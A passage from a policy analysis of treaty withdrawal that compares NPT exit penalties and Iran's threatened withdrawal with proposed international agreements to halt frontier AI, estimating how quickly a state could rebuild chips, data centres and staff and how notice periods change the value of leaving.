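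- Germany wanted all nuclear equipment, technology and know-how that a state had obtained through membership to remain under IAEA safeguards and in peaceful use for ever. It also wanted the parties to agree that a state in breach of the treaty could not use the right to withdraw.
- France argued that a state should remain responsible after leaving for violations it had committed as a member. The Security Council could forbid it to use nuclear materials, facilities and technology acquired from others, and it should return them to the suppliers.
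- Canada proposed annual meetings of the parties, with a standing bureau that could call an emergency session if a state gave notice.

A group of experts organised by Stanford and Princeton universities suggested that the Council announce its response in advance. The Council would declare that leaving the treaty to make weapons with materials or plants acquired as a member is a threat to the peace, and would prepare increasingly severe measures.

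Germany's second idea would have changed the bargain, because Article X lets every party withdraw, including those in breach. The French and Stanford-Princeton proposals are easier to defend because they leave that right intact but stop a state from keeping what it gained by promising not to build weapons. Neither could do much about expertise, since engineers still know how to run a plant after the equipment is gone.

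Proposals to restrict states that leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have led to little, according to *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* by Christopher Ford, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation until January 2021. In 2008 the United States and South Korea called on all states to end nuclear cooperation with any country that left. Luxembourg wanted to restrict all of a departing state's existing nuclear facilities to peaceful use, whoever had supplied them. By Ford's account, the only collective result was Security Council Resolution 1887 of 2009, which "encouraged" suppliers to secure the return of their goods after a withdrawal and "urged" them to require permanent safeguards as a condition of supply, but did not oblige them to do either.

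Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left, made the most detailed proposals in 2020. He accepted that no one could take away the right to withdraw, but he wanted the Security Council to adopt a binding resolution covering any future case. It would give inspectors wider powers in a state that breached its safeguards agreement, keep sensitive plants under safeguards that survive withdrawal, and ban the use of previously safeguarded material in weapons. It would also define any notice of withdrawal as a threat to international peace. Alternatively, that last rule could cover only states that the IAEA had already found in violation. Separately, he wanted the main exporters of nuclear goods to make irreversible safeguards a condition of every sale.

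Penalties agreed in advance would help only to the extent that they took effect without another vote. Under Goldschmidt's plan, the lasting safeguards could be automatic, but the Council would still have to decide on sanctions, and a permanent member could veto them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided that problem through the Council resolution endorsing it, under which earlier sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Russia and China therefore could not veto the return of sanctions in 2025, although both dispute that the sanctions are legally back in force.

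Ford gives several reasons why governments have not adopted Goldschmidt's approach. Iran wants to be able to leave the treaty with little penalty, and so may Saudi Arabia and Turkey, whose leaders have talked of acquiring nuclear weapons. Ford also accuses Russia and China of tolerating proliferation when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. Ford is a former American official, but the two countries' resistance to Council action over North Korea and Iran is consistent with the accusation. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, regard the treaty as unfair because the nuclear powers have not disarmed, and they do not want to be bound more tightly to it.

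Ford accepts that some withdrawals could be justified. If American alliances collapsed and Russia or China were about to invade a country such as Poland or Japan, he thinks it would be wrong to insist that the country go without nuclear weapons. But he overstates his legal support. He writes that the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival were at stake, when the Court said it could not reach a definite conclusion on that question.

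Ford's alternative is for willing governments to act without the Security Council. They would pass laws that impose sanctions automatically when a state leaves after violating the treaty, write return clauses into their nuclear supply agreements, and announce with their allies that they would treat such an exit as a security threat. They would also strengthen their alliances, so that no ally felt it had to leave. Ford concedes that this would be less effective than binding Council resolutions. It would still make some penalties more certain, because a government would have to change its own law to avoid imposing the sanctions. Boutherin, in *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Withdrawal Clause*, gives the Council a larger role and wants it to be able to act on any withdrawal that suggests a violation.

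### Exit penalties and covert breach

Harsher exit terms may keep states from joining a treaty. This is mainly a concern for new agreements, since nearly every country has already joined the NPT. In the worked example, some governments would sign only if they had a right to leave, and a heavy enough penalty for leaving would make that right worthless to them.

The penalties for leaving may also encourage members to breach the treaty secretly. A state incurs the exit cost whenever it leaves, but is penalised for a secret programme only if someone discovers it. In the worked example, leaving is worth 29.4 to the state once the need has arisen. A secret programme that takes the same twelve months is worth 39.4 if no one finds out, because the state avoids the exit cost of 10. Suppose discovery stops the programme, wastes the 30 spent on rebuilding and brings penalties of 40. The state then does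 better to leave openly if the chance of discovery is above about 9 per cent.

If other governments raise the exit cost from 10 to 30, leaving brings only 9.4, and breaching the treaty in secret becomes the better choice whenever the chance of discovery is below about 27 per cent. Raising the penalty for a discovered breach by 20 as well lowers that threshold only to about 23 per cent. The example ignores that secrecy would probably slow the work, but it shows how a higher exit cost can encourage secret breaches. The other parties would then also lose the warning that a lawful exit gives them.

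Supporters of penalties can limit them to states that have already violated the treaty, as many of the proposals do. Members that had complied could then leave without penalty, but violators could not escape punishment by withdrawing, which would make covert breach less attractive. Someone would still have to establish the violation. The IAEA's board can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, but Ford notes that the agency has no power to find a breach of the NPT itself, so each government has to judge that alone or with others. He adds that non-aligned states have opposed even penalties limited to violators.

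Better inspection can also discourage secrecy. If the chance of discovery in the example were 40 per cent, raising the exit cost to 30 would not make secrecy attractive. Inspection and exit penalties therefore work best together, and raising the penalties without improving inspection could do more harm than good. Ford wants suppliers to sell nuclear technology only to states that accept the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access.

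### Iran's unused right to leave

Iran suffered several of the usual costs of leaving the NPT while it was still a party. The IAEA's board found it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June (IAEA report in Tabnak, *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council*, 2026). UN sanctions returned later that year. On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). A memorandum signed in June was meant to end the war, but the sixty days it allowed for negotiating a final agreement ran out in August.

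Iran responded to the 2025 attacks by restricting inspections without leaving the treaty. Parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, with 221 of the 223 members present in favour, according to Mehr News Agency's *Withdrawal from the NPT*. The president signed the law on 2 July 2025. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as Bushehr, but not the bombed ones (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). It has therefore avoided much of the inspection that withdrawal would end, without giving notice of withdrawal.

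After the attacks of February 2026, members of Iran's parliament registered bills to leave the NPT. In September they submitted another to the board that sets parliament's agenda, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Most details of these bills come from Iranian media, but foreign outlets confirm the debate. Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026) quoted the deputy speaker in late September saying parliament would consider withdrawal, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported on the discussion in mid-November. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, also called on the authorities to discuss leaving, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation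 Treaty*.

Iran's parliament cannot decide alone to leave the NPT. On 23 November, the chairman of its national security committee said members would quickly pass a bill once the state's leadership had decided (TASS, *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). The foreign ministry said the same day that it had heard of no such decision and that Iran was still a party (TASS, *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*; Interfax, *Tehran Says It Is Still a Party to the NPT*). There was no sign that Iran had given notice of withdrawal.

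#### What the threat has gained

Iranian officials have tried to use the right to leave as leverage. In September Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said that whether Iran left would depend on how Washington behaved. He said Iran's conditions for ending the war were an end to hostilities on all fronts, the release of frozen Iranian assets and the lifting of the naval blockade.

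In late October Iran threatened to leave the treaty if American strikes resumed, according to *Iran Has Not Yet Decided Whether to Leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Mamaev, 2026). The threat had produced no visible concession by late November. American and Iranian officials had communicated indirectly in New York in September, but they had been negotiating on and off for months, so the threat may have had nothing to do with it. On 17 November American aircraft hit a missile site on the Iranian island of Qeshm, according to *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (JNS, 2026). Six days later Iran was still a party to the treaty. Its leaders may not count a single strike, which an American official called self-defence, as a return to war, but a threat loses force if its condition appears to have been met and nothing happens.

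Iran has also weakened its threat to leave the NPT by shutting out inspectors. Regular inspection is one of the main things other governments lose when a state leaves, and Iran has already ended it at the sites that worry them most. If Iran left, they would still lose its legal promise not to build a bomb, and with it much of the basis for demanding that inspectors return.

#### What membership has protected

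Iran was attacked and sanctioned while it was a party to the NPT, so the threat of either now gives it less reason to stay than it would give a state at peace. Membership may still have preserved Russian and Chinese support. When the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, both countries voted against, and the Arms Control Association thinks their opposition makes Council action unlikely. The Kremlin has also said that it regards the NPT as the cornerstone of non-proliferation and does not want Iran to leave, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *No Decision Yet on Iran's Withdrawal from the NPT*. Sputnik's *Iran Remains a Party to the NPT and Has Not Decided to Withdraw* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry, when asked whether the country needed Russian and Chinese consent to change its nuclear policy, said it would consult them but decide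 for itself. If Iran left against their wishes, they might be less willing to protect it in the Council, and Russia might stop supplying fuel for Bushehr.

Leaving could also bring a heavier attack. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, argued in the journal *Middle East Policy* in 2026 that if Iran left the treaty to build a weapon, its enemies might strike before it had a credible deterrent. Iran would also lose legal and diplomatic protection that he considers valuable. The three months' notice would add to the danger because those enemies would know roughly how long they had to act.

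For now, Iran would gain little from withdrawing except legal freedom. JNS puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at about 440 kilograms, and the IAEA cannot verify its location or condition. Withdrawal would not repair the bombed plants or make an attack less likely. By staying, Iran keeps its right to leave and can wait to see whether the war resumes.

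## How quickly a halted AI programme could restart

No state has halted a frontier AI programme and later resumed it. Some companies paused training in 2026, but they kept their staff and hardware, so their pauses are weak evidence about a halt under a treaty. Estimates of the rebuilding time must therefore start from a programme's parts: chips, data centres, chip factories, trained models, methods, data and staff. A state can rebuild several of these at once, so the rebuilding time depends on the slowest. The state must then train a new model, which takes weeks or months more.

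### Chips

Developers train frontier models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, although a few can run the finished model. Because the same chips can do both jobs, a company that stops training can use its chips to run models for paying customers and switch them back to training later.

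Chips lose value mainly because newer ones are better. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a data centre that xAI (now SpaceXAI) opened in Memphis in 2024 provided about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt that September. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the company's newer site nearby provided about 1,180 per megawatt in June 2026. Chips from 2024 still work, but a state that restarted with them would need over 60 per cent more electricity for the same calculation than with the newer site's chips.

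A large cluster is hard to hide while running because satellites can see its cooling equipment. Stored chips need no cooling or power, and Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile them. According to *AI data centers*, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Intelligence agencies could find more, but a state might still hide a reserve of chips from the other parties, which would shorten its rebuilding time.

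### Data centres and power

Finke cites construction times of about 4 months for the fastest completed data centre and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one. The four-month figure matches Colossus 1. Construction began on 24 April 2024, and by 2 September, 131 days later, the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents and 139 megawatts to power them. xAI saved time by converting a former Electrolux factory.

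xAI's twelve-month target for Colossus 2 proved optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 239 megawatts for computing hardware by October 2025, 490 by April 2026 and 946 by mid-June. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* uses a default under which cooling and other overheads add about 40 per cent at a site like this. On that basis, the site's total power passed one gigawatt between April and June 2026, 13 to 16 months after land clearing began on 28 February 2025. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

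Colossus 2 also had a head start because xAI used an existing warehouse. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that xAI bought the building in March 2025 and had about 200 megawatts of cooling in place by late August. Most builders take longer, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a typical time of one to two years for a site on the scale of Colossus 1 and one to three years for a very large one.

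Buildings and power connections decay slowly, so a state that loses its chips but keeps its sites saves much of the time a new site would take. When Epoch AI lacks direct evidence, it assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. A building that had held chips before might take less time. The state would still have to pay most of the cost, since computing hardware accounts for about $30 billion of the typical $44 billion cost of a gigawatt of server power.

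The size of the site the state needs depends on what others have built during the halt. A cluster like the original Colossus 1 would restore a programme of 2024 size in about four months. By late November 2026, however, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about fifteen times as many as the original Colossus 1. If outsiders keep building, a competitive programme will take longer to rebuild as the halt continues.

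### Chip factories

A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Most of these chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In its *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, describes its draft agreement, under which chip factories would accept international monitoring or shut down.

A state that has lost its chips can order more if chip factories are still running and suppliers are willing to sell. An export ban would therefore slow rebuilding as well as make withdrawal more damaging to the state. A state without its own advanced chip industry might be unable to restart until the ban ended or smugglers got round it.

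If a country's chip factories have closed, restarting the programme would probably take years. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, using a manufacturing process it already ran in Taiwan. A mothballed factory should restart sooner, but its machines need upkeep and its engineers may have left. A country that had to develop its own process could wait much longer, since Barnett notes that new processes have historically taken decades to mature. It also could not easily hide the attempt, because the industry depends on so few equipment suppliers.

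### Model weights, methods and data

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Barnett puts the weights of the leading openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers make many copies during training, because they run the model on many chips at once and save intermediate versions. A government can delete every copy and still be unable to prove that it did, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

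A halted state's old models, code, training methods and data are all files, so the other parties must assume that it can recover them almost at once. The files don't wear out, though data goes out of date and engineers have to adapt code to new chips. The state would still lack the more capable model it would have trained next.

Separated plutonium, like model weights, keeps for a very long time, since the isotope used in weapons has a half-life of about 24,000 years. But inspectors can weigh plutonium, and because it cannot be copied, a state that ships it abroad no longer has it. This would have been true of North Korea's stored fuel if it had been shipped out. A state that hands over its model weights, however, may have kept a copy.

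A data centre is more like a reactor, because it is large, expensive and visible, and it produces what the state wants. But a reactor of a given size produces plutonium at a fairly steady maximum rate, while better methods let the same chips train a more capable model. A state can also truck the chips to another site, which is hardly possible with a reactor.

### Skilled staff

Barnett says relatively few researchers can significantly advance frontier AI. A government would find it hard to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. For the same reason, a few departures could slow a lawful restart.

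Engineers would keep much of the skill needed for a restart if the halt still let them run existing models and train small ones. Without chips, many would move to other industries or to countries outside the agreement. Nobody has measured how long it would take to bring such a team back together.

MIRI cites the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work, as a precedent for enforcing limits on research. A similar scheme for AI would make researchers less likely to sell their skills abroad. It would also keep them available for a restart.

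If a state keeps a model that can do AI research, the model could replace some of the missing staff, and limits on human researchers would do much less to slow a restart. Barnett points out that such a model could improve training methods without any new large training run.

### Three kinds of halt

The table combines these parts into rough rebuilding times, not counting the training run that follows. Construction records support the figures for data centres, but the other figures are judgements.

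| What happens to the chips | What the state must do to restart | Rebuilding time |
|---|---|---|
| They stay in use for permitted work | Reassign them to training | Days to weeks |
| Inspectors monitor them in a few sites at home | Restore full use of the sites and reassign the chips | Weeks to months |
| The state gives them up but keeps the buildings, and factories still sell chips | Buy and install new chips | About 5 months if suppliers deliver at once, otherwise longer |
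| The state gives up chips and buildings, and factories still sell chips | Build new sites and fill them | About 4 months for a small site in a converted building, 1 to 3 years for a very large one |
| The state gives up its chips and the factories close | Reopen or build factories, then make and install chips | Probably several years |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes capping the size of training runs while letting people go on using existing AI. A cap with no further controls would leave the chips running, the power connected and the engineers at work. Rebuilding would take almost no time, so nearly all the delay before training could resume would come from the notice period. In the worked example, a state with a similarly intact programme and three months' notice gives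 up only about a quarter of the programme's value.

The MIRI draft goes further by requiring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be moved to monitored sites. It would also let inspectors limit the speed of the connections between chips that large training runs rely on, so a departing state might have to replace network equipment before it could train at full scale. Barnett mentions a stricter last resort, in which states switch their chips off and let rivals' inspectors confirm it, but the chips would still be there after the inspectors left.

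If a state's chips are monitored, its rebuilding time depends mainly on who controls them after it withdraws. If the chips are on its territory and work without anyone else's permission, monitoring warns the other parties but adds little to the rebuilding time. If they are abroad, the state has in effect lost them. Finke describes proposals in which the parties would hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could stop it by withholding them. A state that left without the keys would have to break the locks or buy new chips, so rebuilding could take as long as if it had destroyed its hardware.

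Of these halts, only removing or destroying the chips reliably delays a state that still controls its own territory. With an effective delay of 24 months, the state in the worked example gives up 90 per cent of the programme's value. But the delay shrinks to months if the buildings remain and a supplier has chips in stock.

### What each month of delay costs

The worked example assumed that a capability loses 3 per cent of its value with each month of delay. For AI, the rate depends heavily on whether anyone else continues developing it.

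#### If outsiders continue

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a cluster of fixed size shrinks relative to the record by about 9.4 per cent a month, or 70 per cent a year. If the value of a capability fell at the same rate, the resumption option in the worked example would be worthless after a delay of about nine months instead of thirty. A state that could restart its intact programme after three months' notice would still have an option worth about 8.5, just over half what the programme was worth.

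That rate is probably too high, because a developer with much less hardware can stay fairly close to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in northern China, has only 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, which is about what the largest American site had in the second half of 2024. Yet Finke puts Chinese models only about seven months behind American ones. A single site is a poor measure of a country's resources, but the contrast suggests that a state restarting its programme could partly catch up by learning from states that had continued theirs.

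A leader that halts alone also has some time before it loses its position. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would take about six months to catch up if American development paused. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses an economic model and finds a longer time. In the model, a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch a halted leader, because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas and it has fewer of these left to draw on as the gap closes. Gan took the six and twelve months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and derived the 81 per cent from them, so none of these figures is a measurement.

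A company that stopped building could lose a lead in hardware within weeks, sooner than a country would. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the record for the largest AI site changed hands five times among Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

The loss from delay may also rise during a halt. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A month's delay would matter little while other countries were far behind, but a great deal once one of them was about to catch up. Estimating the loss at a single monthly rate therefore understates how urgent a restart could become.

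#### If everyone stops

When every developer halts, no outsider pulls ahead. A state that has paused its programme still loses some capacity as its hardware ages and its staff disperse, but its main loss comes from the race that follows withdrawal. Once one party gives notice, its rivals have reason to prepare too, and a capability may be worth far more to the state that gets it first.

That race becomes shorter if the parties keep installing chips for permitted work. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months during a pause, and calculates how long a follower that secretly resumed would take to reach the leader's frozen position. It would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though the gap in capability had not changed. The same should apply to a lawful exit if the leader did not respond. If the agreement also stopped the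 growth of compute, the catch-up time would not shorten.

Gan finds that a follower with as much compute as the leader would need even less time, only 4.4 months from the start of the pause. Two states that could both restart within weeks would therefore have good reason to see a short delay as damaging, even if neither had advanced for years.

### Better methods under a compute limit

Under a limit on training compute, researchers can still find ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A model that needed 100,000 chips before a two-year halt would need about 11,000 after it at the low end of that range, and 28 at the high end. The restarting state could use a smaller site, which it could build faster and hide more easily.

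Developers already differ widely in efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The two models were released about a month apart in 2025, which is very little time for new methods to appear, so much of the difference must reflect what each company knew. A state that halted with inefficient methods could gain a lot by learning better ones that others already used.

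But the yearly estimates come from a period when compute was growing fast, and progress might be slower if compute were limited. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. Developers replaced an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and found a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes save more compute at larger scale, so part of the apparently steady progress in methods may have come from the growth of compute.

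*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives less reason to rely on a compute cap. It catalogues past algorithmic innovations and examines which ones developers could have found under various caps. Even a cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them.

The two findings are compatible, because researchers may be able to discover a method on a few chips even if it saves little until someone uses it on many. During a halt, such methods could accumulate with little visible effect and then produce large gains when training resumed. Researchers would not know in advance which methods worked at scale, so a state restarting its programme would need time and compute to test them.

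How quickly a programme could restart also depends on the kind of halt. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that progress in methods depends on the compute available for experiments and that researchers' labour is not a bottleneck. If that is right, removing the chips slows research much more than capping the size of training runs. The assumption would fail if AI systems could speed up research without more compute. Barnett thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require limits on research as well, which are harder to verify than limits on data centres.

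Growing stocks of chips can also make a restart faster than the original effort. In Gan's model, progress from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. If the leader waits 36 months at the starting point while its compute keeps growing, the same progress takes 3.6 months after the restart. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) likewise finds that a pause delays the end of this period by less than the length of the pause. It also reports the AI Futures Project's warning that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to very rapid progress once the agreement ended.

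A nuclear state that restarts an old reactor regains roughly the capability it gave up, but a state that leaves an AI agreement after several years might quickly gain much more capability than it gave up. Its option to resume would then be worth more than the worked example suggests. The other parties would have the same opportunity, so the state might also have more to fear from their exits.

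## Withdrawal clauses proposed for AI agreements

How soon a state could restart a halted AI programme depends mainly on what happens to its chips. A withdrawal clause can specify what happens to them as well as the length of notice, and three proposals for limiting frontier AI do this very differently.

No government has adopted any of the three. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to begin talks by November. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the talks to produce a way for the two countries to notify each other about dangerous incidents, but not comprehensive rules. In November President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on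 human control of military SI*. No written statement recorded the agreement, and Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft, concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Four months' notice in a five-year agreement

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the compute used to train an AI model, while some states outside the agreement keep a much smaller but real ability to develop frontier AI. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering catastrophic misuse, severe harm to society and AI that escapes human control. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. Until then, any party could withdraw on four months'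 notice because of extraordinary events.

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a site for them. The notice period is meant to give signatories time to stay ahead of that state. Finke takes the cap to be roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. He uses the four months that the fastest completed site took to build, rather than the twelve planned for a gigawatt-scale one. A signatory that gives notice when construction starts is therefore no longer bound by the agreement when the outsider's site opens.

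This reasoning gives a maximum notice period that holds only if the signatory reacts on the first day. If the signatory takes two months to notice the site or get parliament's approval, the outsider's site opens two months before the signatory may exceed the cap. The signatory still has some margin, because the outsider must then train its model. Finke also assumes that the signatories cannot reliably prevent or foresee an outsider's build-up. If tracking chips gave them eight months' warning before construction began, they could accept a twelve-month notice period.

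Because the agreement has a fixed term, a state that wants to leave in the fifth year can also wait for it to expire, without claiming that anything extraordinary has happened. Finke points out that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could use the time before then to prepare to expand.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no capable outsider existed. In support, he cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The naval treaty is an awkward example because it had a withdrawal clause, which Japan used. It is better evidence that states will accept a long initial period in which they cannot withdraw, in this case almost fifteen years.

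Without a withdrawal clause, a member alarmed by an outsider would have to rely on the general law of treaties. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke thinks that the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories might qualify. But his paper already describes this scenario, so negotiators who had read it would find it hard to show that the change was unforeseen.

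### Six months' notice in the 2023 draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a complete draft treaty that would ban the development, possession and use of AI systems above a compute threshold. The threshold would start at 10^24 FLOP, and the parties would review it at least once a year. The withdrawal clause closely follows the NPT's, with the same supreme-interests test and statement of reasons. A withdrawing state would notify the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, and the withdrawal would take effect six months later. Unlike the NPT, the draft does not require the state to notify the Security Council.

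The draft also places no conditions on a departing state's hardware. Members must report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips, but they may still use them for smaller systems. A member could therefore leave with its chips, buildings and staff intact. It would have had to give up any existing model above the threshold, but other parties could not be sure it had deleted every copy.

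By Finke's method, six months' notice is too long for a cap this low. A thousand H100 chips could perform 10^24 operations in roughly a month, and an outsider could install a thousand chips much faster than it could build a gigawatt site. A lower cap gives members less warning of an outsider's progress, so the notice period they can safely accept is shorter.

### MIRI's exit without chips

The MIRI draft has no end date. Its Article XV repeats the NPT's supreme-interests test almost word for word but requires twelve months' notice to the agreement's technical body. It omits the NPT's requirements to give reasons and to notify the Security Council, which is surprising in a text designed to make leaving difficult.

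The larger change from earlier treaties is that, during those twelve months, the withdrawing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. This includes handing over or permanently disabling its equipment for making advanced chips and every chip cluster above the draft's size limit. The drafters acknowledge in the notes to the article that this goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

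The duty covers far more than a frontier programme because the size limit is only 16 H100-equivalents. Members may use their monitored clusters for permitted work, such as running existing models for businesses and hospitals. A departing state would lose those clusters too, and a country that makes advanced chips would lose that industry.

The other parties could still claim the right to act against a state that left. Article XII authorises what the draft calls protective actions against anyone, member or not, when there is credible evidence that they are working towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes these actions as escalating gradually from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware.

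The draft's notes cite Resolution 1718, the Security Council's response to North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. But the Council was using its own Charter powers, so the resolution is not a precedent for treaty members attacking a former member on their own judgement. The draft justifies such an attack as pre-emptive self-defence, which many governments would dispute. According to the notes, sanctions did not stop North Korea.

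Article XV exists in two versions that impose the same duties under different supervision. The web version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV*, calls the agreement a treaty and has a single agency, the ISIA, receive the withdrawal notice, oversee the removal of the hardware and approve who controls it afterwards. In the longer paper, the technical body receives the notice and shares the oversight with members of the agreement's Executive Council, and the council approves who gets control. Under this arrangement, a departing state would give up its chips on terms set by other governments, probably including its main rivals. It might cooperate more readily with an international agency.

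Neither version sets a deadline within the twelve months for a withdrawing state to give up its chips. If a state could keep them until the last week, it could give notice as a precaution and revoke it when the danger passed. If inspectors disabled the chips in the second month, revoking the notice would not restore them.

The article also makes no exception for a state that withdraws because another party cheated. That state would have to surrender its chips while the cheating party might still have its own. It would do better to stay and ask for protective action, or to suspend the agreement in response to the breach. A strict withdrawal clause could therefore make suspension the normal way out, as it has been for some parties to arms treaties.

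### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have already adopted one AI treaty with a withdrawal clause, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 35 lets a party withdraw from ("denounce") the convention at any time without giving reasons. Withdrawal takes effect three to four months later, on the first day of a month. A state that ratifies once the convention is in force waits just as long to become a party.

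The Council of Europe text is easy to leave partly because its parties have renounced so little. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets parties exempt work that protects their national security. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use. A party may still train a frontier model of any size, so it needs no option to resume a frontier programme. The three-month withdrawal period is therefore a weak precedent for an agreement that would stop frontier programmes.

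The convention was also not in force in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The European Union, which is not a member state, ratified it on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. Portfolio reports that no one else had ratified it by September.

### The worked example for AI

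To adapt the worked example to an AI race, suppose that the capability loses 10 per cent of its value each month and that rebuilding takes four months. That rate of loss is plausible only if outsiders continue developing AI, and four months might be enough for a small site in a converted building. The other numbers stay the same, so the freedom to run the programme is still worth 16.

If the agreement requires four months' notice and allows rebuilding during that time, the capability is worth 100 × 0.9^4, or 65.6, when it arrives. Subtracting 40 for rebuilding and the exit cost leaves 25.6. With a one-in-five chance of needing the capability, the option is worth about 5.1. With twelve months' notice, the capability is worth only 28.2 on arrival, which is less than the 40 needed to regain it, so the state would never leave and the option is worth nothing.

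The table also includes the six-month period from the 2023 draft and two cases in which the state must give up its chips. In those cases, the state needs 24 months to replace them and can start only after it has left the agreement.

| Notice period (months) | Chips on leaving | Effective delay (months) | Resumption option | Surrendered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | kept | 4 | 5.1 | 10.9 |
| 6 | kept | 6 | 2.6 | 13.4 |
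| 12 | kept | 12 | 0 | 16 |
| none | given up | 24 | 0 | 16 |
| 12 | given up | 36 | 0 | 16 |

With these numbers, any effective delay above about 8.7 months makes the option worthless. Compulsory removal of the chips causes a longer delay than this even without a notice period. A state that could leave overnight but needed two years to replace its chips would spend 30 to rebuild a capability that by then was worth 8.

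The option's value under twelve months' notice depends on the rate of decline. At the original 3 per cent a month, the option would still be worth 5.9 to a state that kept its chips. Even at that slower rate, removing the chips reduces the option's value more than lengthening the notice does. With twelve months' notice and two years to replace the chips, the option is again worth nothing.

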